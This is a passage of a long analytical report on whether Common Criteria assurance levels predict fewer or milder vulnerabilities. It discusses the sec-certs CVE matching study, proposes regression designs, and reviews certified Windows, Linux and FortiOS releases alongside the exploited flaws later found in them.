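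The other problem is that the program found no database entry for most of the products. The comparison of counts includes 2,927 certificates with an EAL, but the program matched only 684 certificates in the whole collection. The comparison therefore counts at least 2,243 of the 2,927 as having zero CVEs because the program found no entry for them.

Some of these products probably have no published flaws. Others may appear in the database under another name, perhaps because a larger company bought the vendor. The current sec-certs documentation, *Understanding automated analysis (heuristics)*, warns that an empty list for an unmatched product "says nothing about whether it is affected". It also states that the team has never measured how often the program misses a product that is in the database. The 89% in the team's check measures only wrong matches.

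If false zeros are equally common at every level, they push ρ towards zero and obscure any real difference between levels. If they are more common at high levels, perhaps because specialised government products rarely get database entries, they make those levels look safer than they are.

So many zeros also limit how far ρ can get from zero. If about 190 of the 2,927 certificates had a CVE while they were valid, the other 93% or so are tied at zero. Even if all 190 had been at the lowest levels, ρ could have fallen only to roughly −0.4. The actual ρ of −0.02 is close to zero even within this narrower range, but a reader who expects a clear effect to produce a ρ of −0.8 will misread it.

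### What vendors did about 25 products with known flaws

Janovsky and colleagues also looked at what vendors do when someone finds a flaw in a certified product. Under the assurance continuity procedure, a vendor can extend a certificate to a slightly changed version of the product through a maintenance update. They searched for products in which a CVE appeared between certification and such an update, and read the 25 updates they found.

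Three practices worried them. One vendor issued an update that revised the instructions so that a vulnerable feature, which was off by default, would stay off. The flaw apparently remained in the product. Another vendor used an update to fix three CVEs three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Several other vendors argued that the flaws in their products lay outside the TOE, but gave their reasons in Impact Analysis Reports, which are not public.

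The sample is too small to show how common these practices are. Only about 40 certificates in the sec-certs notebook have both a CVE and a maintenance update, and for about 30 of them the update came after the CVE.

If the vendors are right about the TOE, some CVEs counted against an assurance level in these correlations concern code that no evaluator examined. Janovsky and colleagues count flaws in any part of the named product and say that this generally matches what users expect. That's reasonable for a buyer, because an attacker who gets in through an unexamined portal does the same damage. But a researcher who wants to know whether evaluation removes flaws needs to separate flaws in the code that evaluators examined from flaws in the rest of the product.

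### How a real effect can disappear

Suppose evaluation works as intended, so that an EAL2 evaluation removes 10% of the flaws in the code it covers and an EAL4 evaluation removes 40%. The Tarn 40 is evaluated at EAL4, but its vendor leaves half the code outside the TOE, including the portal for staff working from home. A rival firewall is evaluated at EAL2 with all its code inside the TOE. Each product starts with 100 flaws, spread evenly through its code.

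The Tarn 40 sells well, so many researchers own one, and in five years they find 30% of its remaining flaws. Few people buy the rival, and researchers find 10% of its flaws. The Tarn 40's vendor publishes a CVE for every flaw reported to it, while the rival's vendor does so for one in three.

| | Tarn 40, EAL4 | Rival, EAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws in the code that evaluators examine | 50 | 100 |
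| Flaws removed | 20 | 10 |
| Flaws remaining | 80 | 90 |
| Flaws that researchers find | 24 | 9 |
| CVEs | 24 | 3 |

The Tarn 40's tougher evaluation removed twice as many flaws, but the product still has eight times as many CVEs. Much of the benefit doesn't show in the CVE counts because the evaluation had a narrower scope, and the product's popularity and openness more than offset the rest.

Average severity gives the opposite impression. Suppose researchers find two critical flaws in each firewall that score 9.8, and all the others score 5.0. The rival's vendor publishes the two critical flaws and one minor one, for an average of 8.2. The Tarn 40's vendor publishes two critical flaws and 22 minor ones, for an average of 5.4. The Tarn 40 seems to have much milder flaws, although each firewall has two critical ones.

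Differences in openness could therefore make higher levels go with lower average severity but not with fewer CVEs, which is roughly the pattern in the sec-certs data. Nobody has ruled out this explanation, but the results for flaw remediation count somewhat against it, because products with more demanding procedures had slightly higher average severity.

Comparing different types of product can make evaluation look effective when it isn't. A one-way data gateway contains very little software and might start with five flaws. Even if an EAL7 evaluation finds none of them, the gateway will still have fewer CVEs than either firewall. Product type also affects severity. Attackers can often reach a firewall over the internet, whereas many operating system flaws require an account on the machine, which lowers the base score. If operating systems in the sample tend to have higher levels than network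 devices, average severity will fall as levels rise even if evaluation achieves nothing. The study combined 14 product categories, so this could partly explain its results.

There is some evidence that certified products differ in popularity and scope. *Chain of trust* found that components with higher assurance levels tended to be used in more other certified products (ρ = 0.23), and widely used components are more attractive targets for researchers and attackers. However, most of the heavily used components were chips, which the vulnerability correlations omit. The study also describes vendors that responded to a newly found flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope, and a certified network camera whose Security Target assumes a secure network, so the evaluation excludes one of the most obvious routes of attack.

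### A comparison that could isolate the effect

A regression would let researchers estimate the effect of a grade while holding the other differences constant. For the number of CVEs, it might look like this:

log(expected CVEs) = log(years observed) + β × AVA_VAN grade + product type + vendor + release year + popularity + scope

The coefficient β measures the effect of one additional grade. If β were −0.22, each grade would multiply the expected number of CVEs by e^(−0.22), or about 0.8. A product at AVA_VAN.5 would then have about 41% (0.8⁴) as many CVEs as an otherwise similar product at AVA_VAN.1.

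The other terms deal with the problems in the Tarn 40 example:

- **Years observed:** a certificate that is valid for longer has more time to collect CVEs.
- **Product type:** researchers compare firewalls with firewalls and operating systems with operating systems.
- **Vendor:** researchers compare products from the same company, whose habits of publishing flaws are likely to be similar.
- **Popularity:** sales figures or internet scans can show roughly how many copies are in use.
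- **Scope:** researchers can record which functions the Security Target covers and which it leaves to the surroundings.

Product type can't be used as a proxy for the scope of a certification. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) examined databases and operating systems at EAL4 and EAL4+ and found large differences in the security functions they covered, even among products that followed the same Protection Profile.

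Researchers would also have to confirm by hand which database entry belongs to each product, and treat products with no entry as missing data, not as products with zero vulnerabilities. A few very popular products have far more CVEs than the rest, so researchers should use a negative binomial model, which allows for such uneven counts. They should also group successive versions of a product so that one product line does not count as several independent cases.

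A matched comparison would need fewer assumptions. Researchers could pair two firewalls from the same vendor and year, with similar sales and scope but different AVA_VAN grades. Enough pairs would be hard to find because companies tend to certify similar products at similar levels. When they do not, they usually have a reason, such as a customer with stricter requirements, and that reason may also affect how secure the product is or how hard people attack it.

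Researchers could also compare two parts of the same product. In the example, half of the Tarn 40's code was inside the TOE and half outside. The evaluated half has 30 flaws left, of which researchers find 9. The other half has 50, of which they find 15. Nine is 40% less than 15, the same reduction that was hidden in the comparison with the rival. Popularity and openness cancel out because they affect both halves equally.

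In practice, the parts of a product inside and outside the TOE would rarely be so alike. Vendors may leave the parts they trust least out of the evaluation, and security researchers may concentrate on whichever part faces the internet. Someone would also have to read each CVE and decide whether the flaw was inside the TOE, which is difficult when the Security Target is vague. Even so, this comparison seems the most promising way to find out whether the evaluators' work removes flaws. Repeating it at several AVA_VAN grades, to check whether the gap between the two parts grows, would be most informative.

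When the American scheme stopped using EALs, vendors had to change how they certified their products for reasons unrelated to the products. Researchers could also compare flaws in these vendors' products before and after the change with flaws in products from vendors that kept using EALs in Europe. They would have to allow for other changes over the same years, such as the general rise in reported vulnerabilities.

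To study exploitation, researchers could keep most of these variables and replace the number of CVEs with whether, or how soon, a flaw in the product enters the known-exploited catalogue, which would be closer to what matters to buyers. Vincent Danen, Red Hat's vice president of product security, made a related argument in a 2024 conference talk. *Security certification research highlighted at the International Common Criteria Conference* (Ukrop, 2025) summarises his view that vendors should decide which flaws to fix first by considering both how severe they are and how likely attackers are to exploit them. Red Hat sells certified operating systems and supports the sec-certs project, though the study's findings do little to promote certification.

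The main obstacle to a regression is the lack of data. About 190 certificates across 14 product categories is an average of about 14 per category, before any division by vendor or grade. The collection has since grown by about 30%, to nearly 7,000 certificates, and careful matching by hand could recover many of the missing products. Exploited flaws are much rarer than CVEs, so a study of exploitation would have even less data.

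### Later work and uncertified products

No newer version of the correlations seems to have appeared. The sec-certs *Research* page includes two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, on how certified products refer to and depend on one another. The 2025 paper also covers long-term trends, such as changes in average assurance levels. In slides from March 2026, Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda, who co-wrote the study, still present the correlation of requirements with vulnerabilities as one of the tool's functions. They suggest that certification bodies use it, but give no new figures.

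The sec-certs project also has a *Vulnerability analysis* notebook for FIPS 140, the North American standard for encryption modules, which has its own security levels. The notebook's code uses the same one-sided test and includes only modules with at least one CVE. The project published the notebook without results.

Anyone could repeat the Common Criteria analysis, because the code and data are public, but the results might differ for reasons unrelated to security. The sec-certs matching program now recognises some alternative company names and retries with looser rules when it finds nothing. If a certificate has no EAL, the program also assigns it the lowest one among the associated Protection Profiles, which probably explains the EAL1 labels on recent American certificates. A new analysis should exclude these labels, or its EAL1 group will include many products that nobody evaluated at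 that level.

The only earlier study of this kind, by Kaluvuri and colleagues, matched products to vulnerabilities by hand. They did this only for operating systems and databases at EAL4+ and compared maintained certificates with unmaintained ones, so their figures can't show whether a higher level helps.

Nobody appears to have compared vulnerability rates in certified products with those in similar uncertified ones. The closest attempt is in the sec-certs study, where Janovsky and colleagues sorted 3,114 vulnerabilities in certified products by the type of programming mistake behind them. The most common was the buffer overflow (892 cases), in which a program handles more data than it has set aside memory for. Next were failure to check input properly (487) and exposure of sensitive information (349). The team compared this ranking with one by Bhandari and others for open-source projects.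 All eight of the most common weaknesses in open-source software were among the 15 most common in certified products.

Programmers who work on certified products therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as other programmers. The comparison covers only the mix of mistakes, not their frequency, so these programmers may still make fewer, or evaluators may catch more. The two groups also overlap, since certified products such as Red Hat's operating system consist largely of open-source software.

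Comparing a certified product directly with its uncertified counterpart would be difficult because the two are often the same software with different settings. A CVE in version 3.2 of the Tarn 40's software usually affects customers whether or not they follow the certified instructions. Researchers would have to compare different products, and vendors that seek certificates differ from those that don't. For example, those that seek certificates are more likely to sell to governments and so to attract capable attackers.

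Following vendors over time would reduce this problem. Researchers could count the flaws a company's programmers introduced in the years before and after it first certified a product, then compare the change with that at similar companies that never sought a certificate. *Chain of trust* gives a reason to expect a difference, since vendors sometimes meet the requirements by adding safeguards that uncertified counterparts lack.

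## Windows and Linux: certified operating systems and their later flaws

Microsoft's record allows a small comparison over time, though nobody has yet made one across vendors. Between 2002 and 2005 the company earned EAL4+ certificates for Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and during the same years it changed how its programmers worked. Its security bulletins list the versions each flaw affects, so readers can check whether a famous worm could have infected the certified version.

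### What the Windows 2000 certificate covered

Microsoft (2002) announced the Windows 2000 certificate on 29 October 2002, after several years of work. Its chief technology officer, Craig Mundie, put the cost at many millions of dollars, according to Information Security News. The plus sign in the certificate's EAL4+ rating stood for a systematic procedure for fixing reported flaws.

The certificate covered Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 (a bundle of updates) and one hotfix, Q326886. The hotfix repaired a flaw in the Network Connection Manager that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Security Target lists eight Compaq and Dell computer models.

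NIAP, which runs the American scheme, describes the testing in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). Evaluators from the laboratory SAIC ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages a network's accounts). They ran each of Microsoft's manual tests on one configuration and wrote their own tests for areas they thought Microsoft had missed or covered poorly. Under version 2.1 of the standard, then in force, EAL4 also required them to read a sample of the source code and look for flaws an attacker with low attack potential could use.

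The target of evaluation (TOE) was large. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) divides it into 156 subcomponents, including the driver for the computer's beep. The document excludes e-mail services, certificate authority services, web-based applications and firewall functions.

Most of the security requirements came from the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, derived from a set of government requirements dated December 1985. CAPP assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and requires protection against accidental or casual attempts to get around the controls. The NSA states that the profile is unsuitable against determined, hostile and well-funded attackers. CAPP also assumes that administrators are competent and follow the manual, that the computers are in a building with controlled access,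 and that every other system they communicate with is under the same management and security policy.

CAPP requires only EAL3, so Microsoft went one level higher than it had to. The profile lists no threats because the NSA derived the profile's objectives from policies, such as holding users accountable for their actions. Microsoft added nine threats in the Security Target. In one, the system fails to keep out an unauthorised user, who then acts as the administrator.

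The documents differ on how much hostility the system had to withstand. NIAP's report describes a "relatively benign environment" but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls. The Security Target, by contrast, assumes that authorised users cooperate.

### Eighteen months of attacks

Attackers soon found serious flaws in the certified version. The table shows three that they exploited within about eighteen months of the certificate.

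| Attack | Microsoft's bulletin | Certified version vulnerable? | Faulty component | Windows Server 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through the web server | March 2003 | Yes | ntdll.dll, a core system file | Not affected |
| Blaster worm | July 2003 | Yes | DCOM, which lets programs on different computers work together | Critical |
| Sasser worm | April 2004 | Yes | LSASS, which checks logins | Low: only a local administrator could exploit it |

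All three flaws were buffer overflows in components that the Security Target's appendix lists as part of the TOE. None of these attacks can therefore be attributed to code that the vendor left out of the evaluation.

When Microsoft (2003) published the March bulletin, attackers were already using the flaw against Windows 2000 machines that ran the built-in web server. The Security Target excludes web-based applications, so the vendor could argue that attacks through the web server were out of scope. But anyone who could log on to the machine could also reach the faulty file without the web server.

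Blaster and Sasser didn't depend on any excluded feature. An infected computer sent a malformed message to a service on another computer, and the service ran the attacker's code with full control of the machine. The attacker needed no account. Microsoft (2003) noted that the service with the July flaw was on by default in all versions of Windows. *SMB NT MS04 011*, an entry in the Vulners vulnerability database, links Sasser to the April 2004 flaw.

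These attacks let an outsider take over an administrator's powers, and one of the nine threats covered by the evaluation describes that almost word for word. However, the evaluation also assumed that no connected computer was hostile. An office that connected Windows 2000 directly to the internet violated that assumption. An office that kept its machines behind a firewall did not, at least until somebody came back from a trip and plugged in an infected laptop. Microsoft made much the same distinction in its July bulletin, which said that firewalls would normally block the vulnerable ports from the internet but that the ports would normally be open inside a company's network.

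The worms are probably best understood as a threat that the evaluation covered, carried out in an environment outside its scope. This distinction was of little practical help to customers, since few offices in 2003 could guarantee that every computer on the network followed the same policy.

The worms also don't show that SAIC's evaluators did a poor job, because the certificate covered resistance only to attackers with low attack potential. Microsoft credits a specialist group, the Last Stage of Delirium, with discovering the July flaw, which may well have taken more skill and time than such an attacker is assumed to have. As with the malformed packet in the Tarn 40, it no longer mattered how hard the flaw had been to find once someone had written a worm.

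A more basic limit of EAL4 is that evaluators don't have to ask whether a product would be safer without some of its interfaces. They check that the interfaces behave as the vendor describes. In the Sasser bulletin, Microsoft (2004) reported removing the vulnerable code entirely from Windows 2000 Professional and Windows XP, because neither needed the interface it belonged to.

In September 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced three more vulnerabilities in the service that Blaster had attacked. In October Microsoft (2003) told customers to disable the Messenger Service immediately because of another critical buffer overflow. This service, which displayed messages on a user's desktop, was also in the TOE. Customers who installed the patches were safer but no longer ran the exact version named on the certificate.

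### Shapiro's criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism of the certificate predates all these attacks. Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, called it a rigorous government confirmation that Windows security was inadequate. Jonathan Shapiro was an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An EAL expresses confidence that a product meets its requirements, so it is useless to a buyer who doesn't know what they are. If you need a program that paints the screen black, one that reliably paints it red won't help, whatever its level.
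2. Windows 2000's requirements came from CAPP, which sets determined attackers aside. In practice, Shapiro wrote, customers should keep the system off the internet, avoid e-mail and install software only from developers they trust completely.
3. An EAL4 evaluation reviews documents and procedures, and evaluators don't have to examine the software at all. Shapiro compared it to a financial audit in which nobody checks the numbers.
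4. The certificate therefore gives buyers good reason to believe that Windows 2000 meets an inadequate set of requirements.

Shapiro's first premise is right. Even Jarvis (2004), who criticizes Shapiro in the detailed blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agrees that neither a level nor a profile means much to customers who haven't checked it against their own needs. Jarvis blames buyers who compare products by EAL alone and tells them to read the Security Target.

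Jarvis also accepts that CAPP isn't enough for a system on the internet, but asks who ever said that it was. But a customer who read only Microsoft's announcement could easily have expected protection from internet attackers. The announcement promoted the evaluation's "real-world" scenarios, including virtual private networks, and quoted a Gartner analyst who said that certification at these high levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases. It did not mention that the profile assumed a non-hostile user community.

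Shapiro's third premise is false as stated. Jarvis quotes the evaluation methodology, which requires EAL4 evaluators to examine a subset of the implementation and to keep sampling if they find cause for concern. The Windows 2000 Security Target includes this requirement. Shapiro soon described EAL4 more favorably. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list reply from early November, Shapiro (2002) called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 "significant and meaningful" because EAL4 evaluators examine the design documents.

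Still, Shapiro was more accurate about the practical effect than about the rule. Jarvis cites an estimate of 60 million lines of code for Windows 2000. Evaluators who sample a program of that size will leave most of it unread, and a mistake in a single line can cause a buffer overflow. Finding the flaw behind Blaster required reading the right function closely or sending the service the right kind of malformed message.

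The conclusion is also too strong. Passing weak requirements doesn't show how a product would do against stronger ones, so the certificate couldn't confirm that Windows was insecure. The worms were much better evidence of that. They also count partly against Shapiro's view that the most important problems in Windows and Unix were in the design, not the implementation, because the three exploited flaws were ordinary coding mistakes. Design did contribute to the damage, though, since the faulty services listened on the network and ran with full privileges.

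Defenders of the certificate made a more modest case for it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) argued that it showed Windows 2000 to be "securable" rather than secure. This argument has some merit. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists an administrator's guide, a user's guide and a secure configuration guide that the company wrote to support the evaluation, along with files of ready-made settings. An administrator who applied these settings probably had a better-protected machine than one who accepted the defaults. Microsoft warned customers to test the settings first, because it had chosen them to meet the certification requirements.

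In the comments on TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*, a reader who had run a vendor's certification programme wrote that evaluation can improve a product's design, documentation and testing. Another reader called it only a sales tool. Neither gave figures, and the Windows 2000 documents don't show whether evaluation improved that product. NIAP's account of the testing doesn't mention any vulnerability that SAIC found or Microsoft fixed, and part of the laboratory's own report is proprietary.

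### Server 2003: the same level after a change in development

In late 2005 Microsoft received EAL4+ certificates for Windows XP with Service Pack 2 and Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 1. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* lists the editions and names SAIC as the laboratory, as for Windows 2000. TaoSecurity reports that the profile was also the same, CAPP, with the same addition for flaw remediation. If Server 2003 had fewer or milder flaws than Windows 2000, the assurance level can't be the reason, because it was the same for both.

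Microsoft's own explanation was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps that it added to ordinary software development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes these steps. Before writing code, a product team lists what an attacker might want and which interfaces give access to it, a step called threat modelling. The team switches off features that most customers don't need. During development, programmers use tools to scan the source code for common mistakes, and they "fuzz" the interfaces by feeding them malformed input to see what breaks. Colleagues then review the riskiest code again in a concentrated "security push", and a separate security team examines the product before release. Windows Server 2003 went through its push in early 2002, before Microsoft had formally adopted most of the process.

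These steps target the mistakes behind Blaster and Sasser much more directly than an EAL4 evaluation did. In their description of the process, Lipner and Howard, both at Microsoft, mention Common Criteria as one source of requirements for security features, not as a way of finding flaws.

Microsoft's figures show a large improvement. eWeek reported 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 before the SDL and 24 for Windows Server 2003, 61% fewer. In an interview on Microsoft's news site, Howard said that Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in the first year after release. Howard's figure is more useful because it compares the two products over the same length of time.

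Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and Server 2003 in April 2003, and neither had a certificate during its first year. The 63% drop therefore came before certification could have done much for either product, although Microsoft was already preparing for evaluations during part of this time.

The April 2004 bulletin that fixed the Sasser flaw allows a second comparison because it rates each of its 14 vulnerabilities separately for every version of Windows. At that point, Windows 2000 was certified and the two newer systems were not.

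| | Windows 2000 | Windows XP | Windows Server 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria status in April 2004 | EAL4+ | Not yet certified | Not yet certified |
| Vulnerabilities affecting it | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Rated critical | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rated low | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Windows 2000, the certified system, had the most flaws, and the uncertified Server 2003 had the fewest. This doesn't show that certification did harm, because Windows 2000 was older and researchers had had three more years to examine it. The comparison also uses only one bulletin out of many, and another bulletin rated the flaw that Blaster exploited as critical on both systems.

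Microsoft had an interest in showing that its new process worked, and its bulletin counts are an imperfect measure because one bulletin can contain many flaws, as the one with 14 did in April 2004. Server 2003 may also have benefited from new features and stricter default settings that a company could adopt without the rest of the SDL. Even so, a drop of about 60% is large, and the changes Microsoft made should prevent these particular mistakes. The Windows record is better evidence for changing how programmers work than for certifying the result at EAL4. It can't show whether EAL5 or EAL6 would have done more, because Microsoft never took Windows that far.

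Flaws continued to appear after the second round of certificates. Microsoft (2008) announced a flaw in LSASS that let someone already running programs on a machine take complete control of it. It affected every supported edition of Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003. NIAP's report on Windows 2000 covers users who overstep their privileges, so it is hard to blame the assumptions about the network this time. Later that year the Conficker worm spread through a critical flaw in the Server service, which handles shared files and printers. The certified versions, XP with Service Pack 2 and Server 2003 with Service Pack 1, were both vulnerable.

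### Linux at EAL4+ and the current certificates

Shapiro wrote that commercial systems such as Linux met no better requirements than Windows, though he thought they were harder to break into. Linux vendors soon sought the same certificates. SUSE's server system went from EAL2+ in 2003 to EAL3+ in 2004, and its next major version reached EAL4+ in 2005. CAPP required a detailed log of security events, which Linux lacked, so developers added one. Certification clearly improved Linux by adding this feature, which helps administrators find out what an intruder did but doesn't remove flaws such as buffer overflows.

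Jarvis had hoped to see an evaluation of SELinux, a Linux extension that enforces central rules ordinary users can't override. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, which includes SELinux, received an EAL4+ certificate in 2007 against CAPP and two other profiles, one of which has stricter rules on access to classified data. This answered part of Shapiro's complaint about weak requirements. In 2009, researchers at Google reported a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, since 2001. Any logged-in user could exploit it to take over the machine. Stricter access rules offer limited protection against such a flaw because the kernel enforces them.

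Attackers have exploited similar flaws. In 2016 a Linux developer discovered one, later named Dirty COW, after capturing an attack that used it. The flaw let an ordinary user change files they were only supposed to read, and it is now in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, which had earned EAL4+ certification in 2012.

The newer Windows and Red Hat certificates usually have no assurance level. Vendors certify these systems against the Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems, which, unlike CAPP, lists attacks over the network and attacks by malicious local software as threats. The requirements are more realistic than they were in 2002, but the search for vulnerabilities is shallower because the profile includes only AVA_VAN.1. SUSE has continued to seek EAL4+ in Germany, including for Server 15.

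Recent exploited flaws in both families often give full control to an attacker who already has some access. In April 2025 Microsoft patched such a flaw in the Windows component that manages log files, after criminals had used it in ransomware attacks. In May 2024 CISA added a comparable Linux flaw, CVE-2024-1086, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Criminals have used both flaws, although each has a CVSS base score of only 7.8.

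The Linux flaw was present both in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, which is certified without an assurance level, and in SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15, which is certified at EAL4+. Both companies build on the same kernel, so their products inherit most of the same flaws regardless of certification. They can differ in which features they turn on by default and how quickly they deliver a patch.

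## Certified firewalls, VPN gateways and hypervisors attacked in the field

No published study appears to link records of exploited vulnerabilities to certificate levels, so the hypothesis that higher levels lead to fewer exploited vulnerabilities remains untested. The closest data come from the sec-certs project. Its *Vulnerability information* page explains that the project links certificates to CVEs, but it does not link them to records of attacks. Adding attack records would be easy for certificates that already have matched CVEs, because CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities uses the same CVE numbers.

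The sample would be small, though. CISA's *BOD 22-01* estimated that attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. At that rate, the 3,114 vulnerabilities the sec-certs study found in certified products would include at most about 125 exploited ones. The catalogue contains about half a percent of all CVEs, which would mean roughly 15. The true number could be much higher because attackers favour some products over others, but researchers would still have to divide it among many product types and levels.

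The evidence so far consists of individual cases. Most involve firewalls and VPN gateways. These devices let staff connect to an office network over the internet, so attackers can reach them from anywhere.

### What an entry in the catalogue means

Evidence of exploitation is one of CISA's three conditions for listing a flaw. According to the agency's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, failed attempts count as exploitation, for example when an attacker runs malicious code against a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attacks). Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration of the attack don't count. An entry therefore means that somebody tried to use the flaw against a system without permission, but not necessarily that anyone was harmed.

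Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, says that to be listed, a flaw must also matter to US federal civilian agencies, or to infrastructure and allies important to the United States. His *KEVology* explains that most of the evidence comes from security companies, incident responders and other governments. Some vendors report attacks on their products quickly so that customers install the patch, while others say less to protect their reputation. CISA has reason to be cautious, since each entry requires more than 100 agencies to act.

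The rules for those agencies changed in June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued a new directive that, as ExecutiveGov reported, revoked two older ones. Agencies now decide how urgently to patch by considering whether a flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The catalogue remains a tool for setting priorities, and several kinds of exploited flaw are missing from it:

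- **Flaws without a practical remedy.** In early 2026 the list still omitted the Windows flaw behind the BlackLotus malware, because agencies had no simple fix and could hardly stop using Windows.
- **Attacks that CISA's analysts haven't corroborated.** VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a longer list and often adds flaws sooner.
- **Products that federal agencies don't care about.** This probably excludes many products sold mainly in other countries.

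Other lists have their own standards of evidence. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59719 (GCVE-0-2025-59719)* page reproduces an entry from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, for a flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb. The entry relies on a report from Austria's computer emergency team and gives a confidence of 75%.

The date of an entry can also mislead. Network Incidents' *Exploited network-gear CVEs from CISA's KEV* shows that CISA added a 2015 flaw in BIND, a widely used program for looking up internet addresses, in October 2026. A researcher who treated that as the date of the first attack could be wrong by a decade. Researchers sometimes cannot check the date, because SecurityWeek observed that some entries seem to have no public report of an attack. CISA confirmed to the outlet, however, that attackers had exploited every flaw on the list.

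The catalogue also shows why the severity results from sec-certs don't measure exploitation. Of the last twelve flaws that CISA added in 2025, only four had a critical CVSS rating, and two were rated medium. Beardsley calculates that 483 of the 1,488 entries in the catalogue in January 2026, or 32%, could let an attacker outside a network enter it immediately. Attackers use many of the others once they are inside, or in attacks that need a victim to open a file or visit a website.

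### Five exploited flaws in FortiOS

Fortinet has had several versions of FortiOS, the software on its FortiGate firewalls, certified, and attackers have exploited FortiOS repeatedly. The table compares its certificates with entries in CISA's catalogue. In each row, Fortinet lists the certified version number as vulnerable or, for the American certificate, releases of FortiOS 7.2.

| Certified version | Certificate | Exploited flaw | Added to catalogue | Faulty component | Inside the TOE? |
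|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiOS 6.4.9 | EAL4+, August 2023 | CVE-2023-27997 | June 2023 | SSL VPN | No |
| FortiOS 6.4.9 | EAL4+, August 2023 | CVE-2024-21762 | February 2024 | SSL VPN | No |
| FortiOS 7.0.7 | EAL4+ | CVE-2024-55591 | January 2025 | Web administration | Probably |
| FortiOS 7.2 | No level (US), October 2025 | CVE-2025-59718 | December 2025 | FortiCloud sign-on | Unclear |
| FortiOS 7.2.8 | EAL4+, February 2026 | CVE-2025-59718 | December 2025 | FortiCloud sign-on | Unclear |
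| FortiOS 7.2.8 | EAL4+, February 2026 | CVE-2026-24858 | January 2026 | FortiCloud sign-on | Unclear |

A matching version number doesn't prove that the certified software had the flaw. Fortinet makes special builds for certification, and pjang, a Fortinet staff member, describes patched builds for customers who need them. The ordinary and certified copies of FortiOS 6.4.9 can therefore contain different fixes.

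The first two rows show how much depends on the scope of the evaluation. FortiOS offers IPsec and SSL VPNs, and many companies used the SSL version for staff working from home. Attackers exploited it repeatedly. *FortiOS® 6.4 Security Target* (Fortinet, 2023) includes IPsec in the evaluation and excludes SSL VPN. When the evaluators finished in August 2023, the first of these flaws had been in CISA's catalogue for two months. *Certification Report FortiOS 6.4.9* (Brown, 2023) reports that they searched public sources for known vulnerabilities and found nothing exploitable in their own tests. That result is consistent with the catalogue entry because the laboratory did not have to test a feature that the Security Target excluded.

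This is a fair criticism of the certificate, but it also shows how certification could protect customers. A company that followed the certified instructions would not have used SSL VPN, so neither flaw would have let an attacker in. By the *FortiOS® 7.2 Security Target* (2026), Fortinet had moved SSL VPN from its list of excluded features to a list of features that customers must not use if they want to stay within the evaluated configuration. Many customers would have benefited from this advice, but Fortinet could have given it at EAL1, so the benefit doesn't come from the assurance level.

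The third flaw has a stronger case for being in scope. It let an outsider gain full administrator rights through the web interface, which Fortinet included in the evaluations of 6.4 and 7.2. Version 7.0 came between them and probably had the same scope. But the evaluated configurations for 6.4 and 7.2 allow web administration only through a dedicated port on a separate management network. Attackers mostly exploited the flaw on firewalls whose administrators had left the login page open to the internet.

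The assurance level also only loosely determines the amount of testing. The same laboratory, SGS Brightsight, evaluated FortiOS 6.4.9 and 7.2.8, both at EAL4+ with the same addition for flaw remediation. Its evaluators spent two weeks testing 6.4.9. They spent four and a half weeks testing 7.2.8, according to Brown (2026) in *Certification Report FortiOS® 7.2, version 7.2.8*.

### FortiOS 7.2, from Security Target to patch

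The most recent case is the most instructive, because attackers were exploiting ordinary copies of FortiOS while the evaluation was still under way.

Fortinet's Security Target for version 7.2.8 covers the firewall, IPsec VPN, virus scanning, intrusion prevention and administration by console, SSH or web browser. It excludes the hardware, central management, the programming interface that lets other software control the firewall, and several outside login services. One listed threat is an unauthorised person who tries to bypass the firewall's security and use its functions. Fortinet describes the attackers as having low to moderate attack potential. The evaluation included AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to attackers with enhanced-basic potential, one step below moderate.

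FortiOS also lets administrators log in with an account on FortiCloud, Fortinet's online service. At login, the firewall receives a signed message confirming their identity. In late 2025 Fortinet's security team discovered that the firewall did not check the signature properly, so an outsider could forge the message and log in as an administrator. The feature was off by default, but registering the device through the web interface turned it on unless the administrator unticked an option.

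Fortinet announced the flaw, which had a CVSS base score of 9.8, on 9 December 2025 and told customers to update or turn the feature off. Within days, attackers were logging in to firewalls and downloading their configuration files, which can contain scrambled passwords and details of the network's layout. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 16 December and gave federal agencies until 23 December to fix it.

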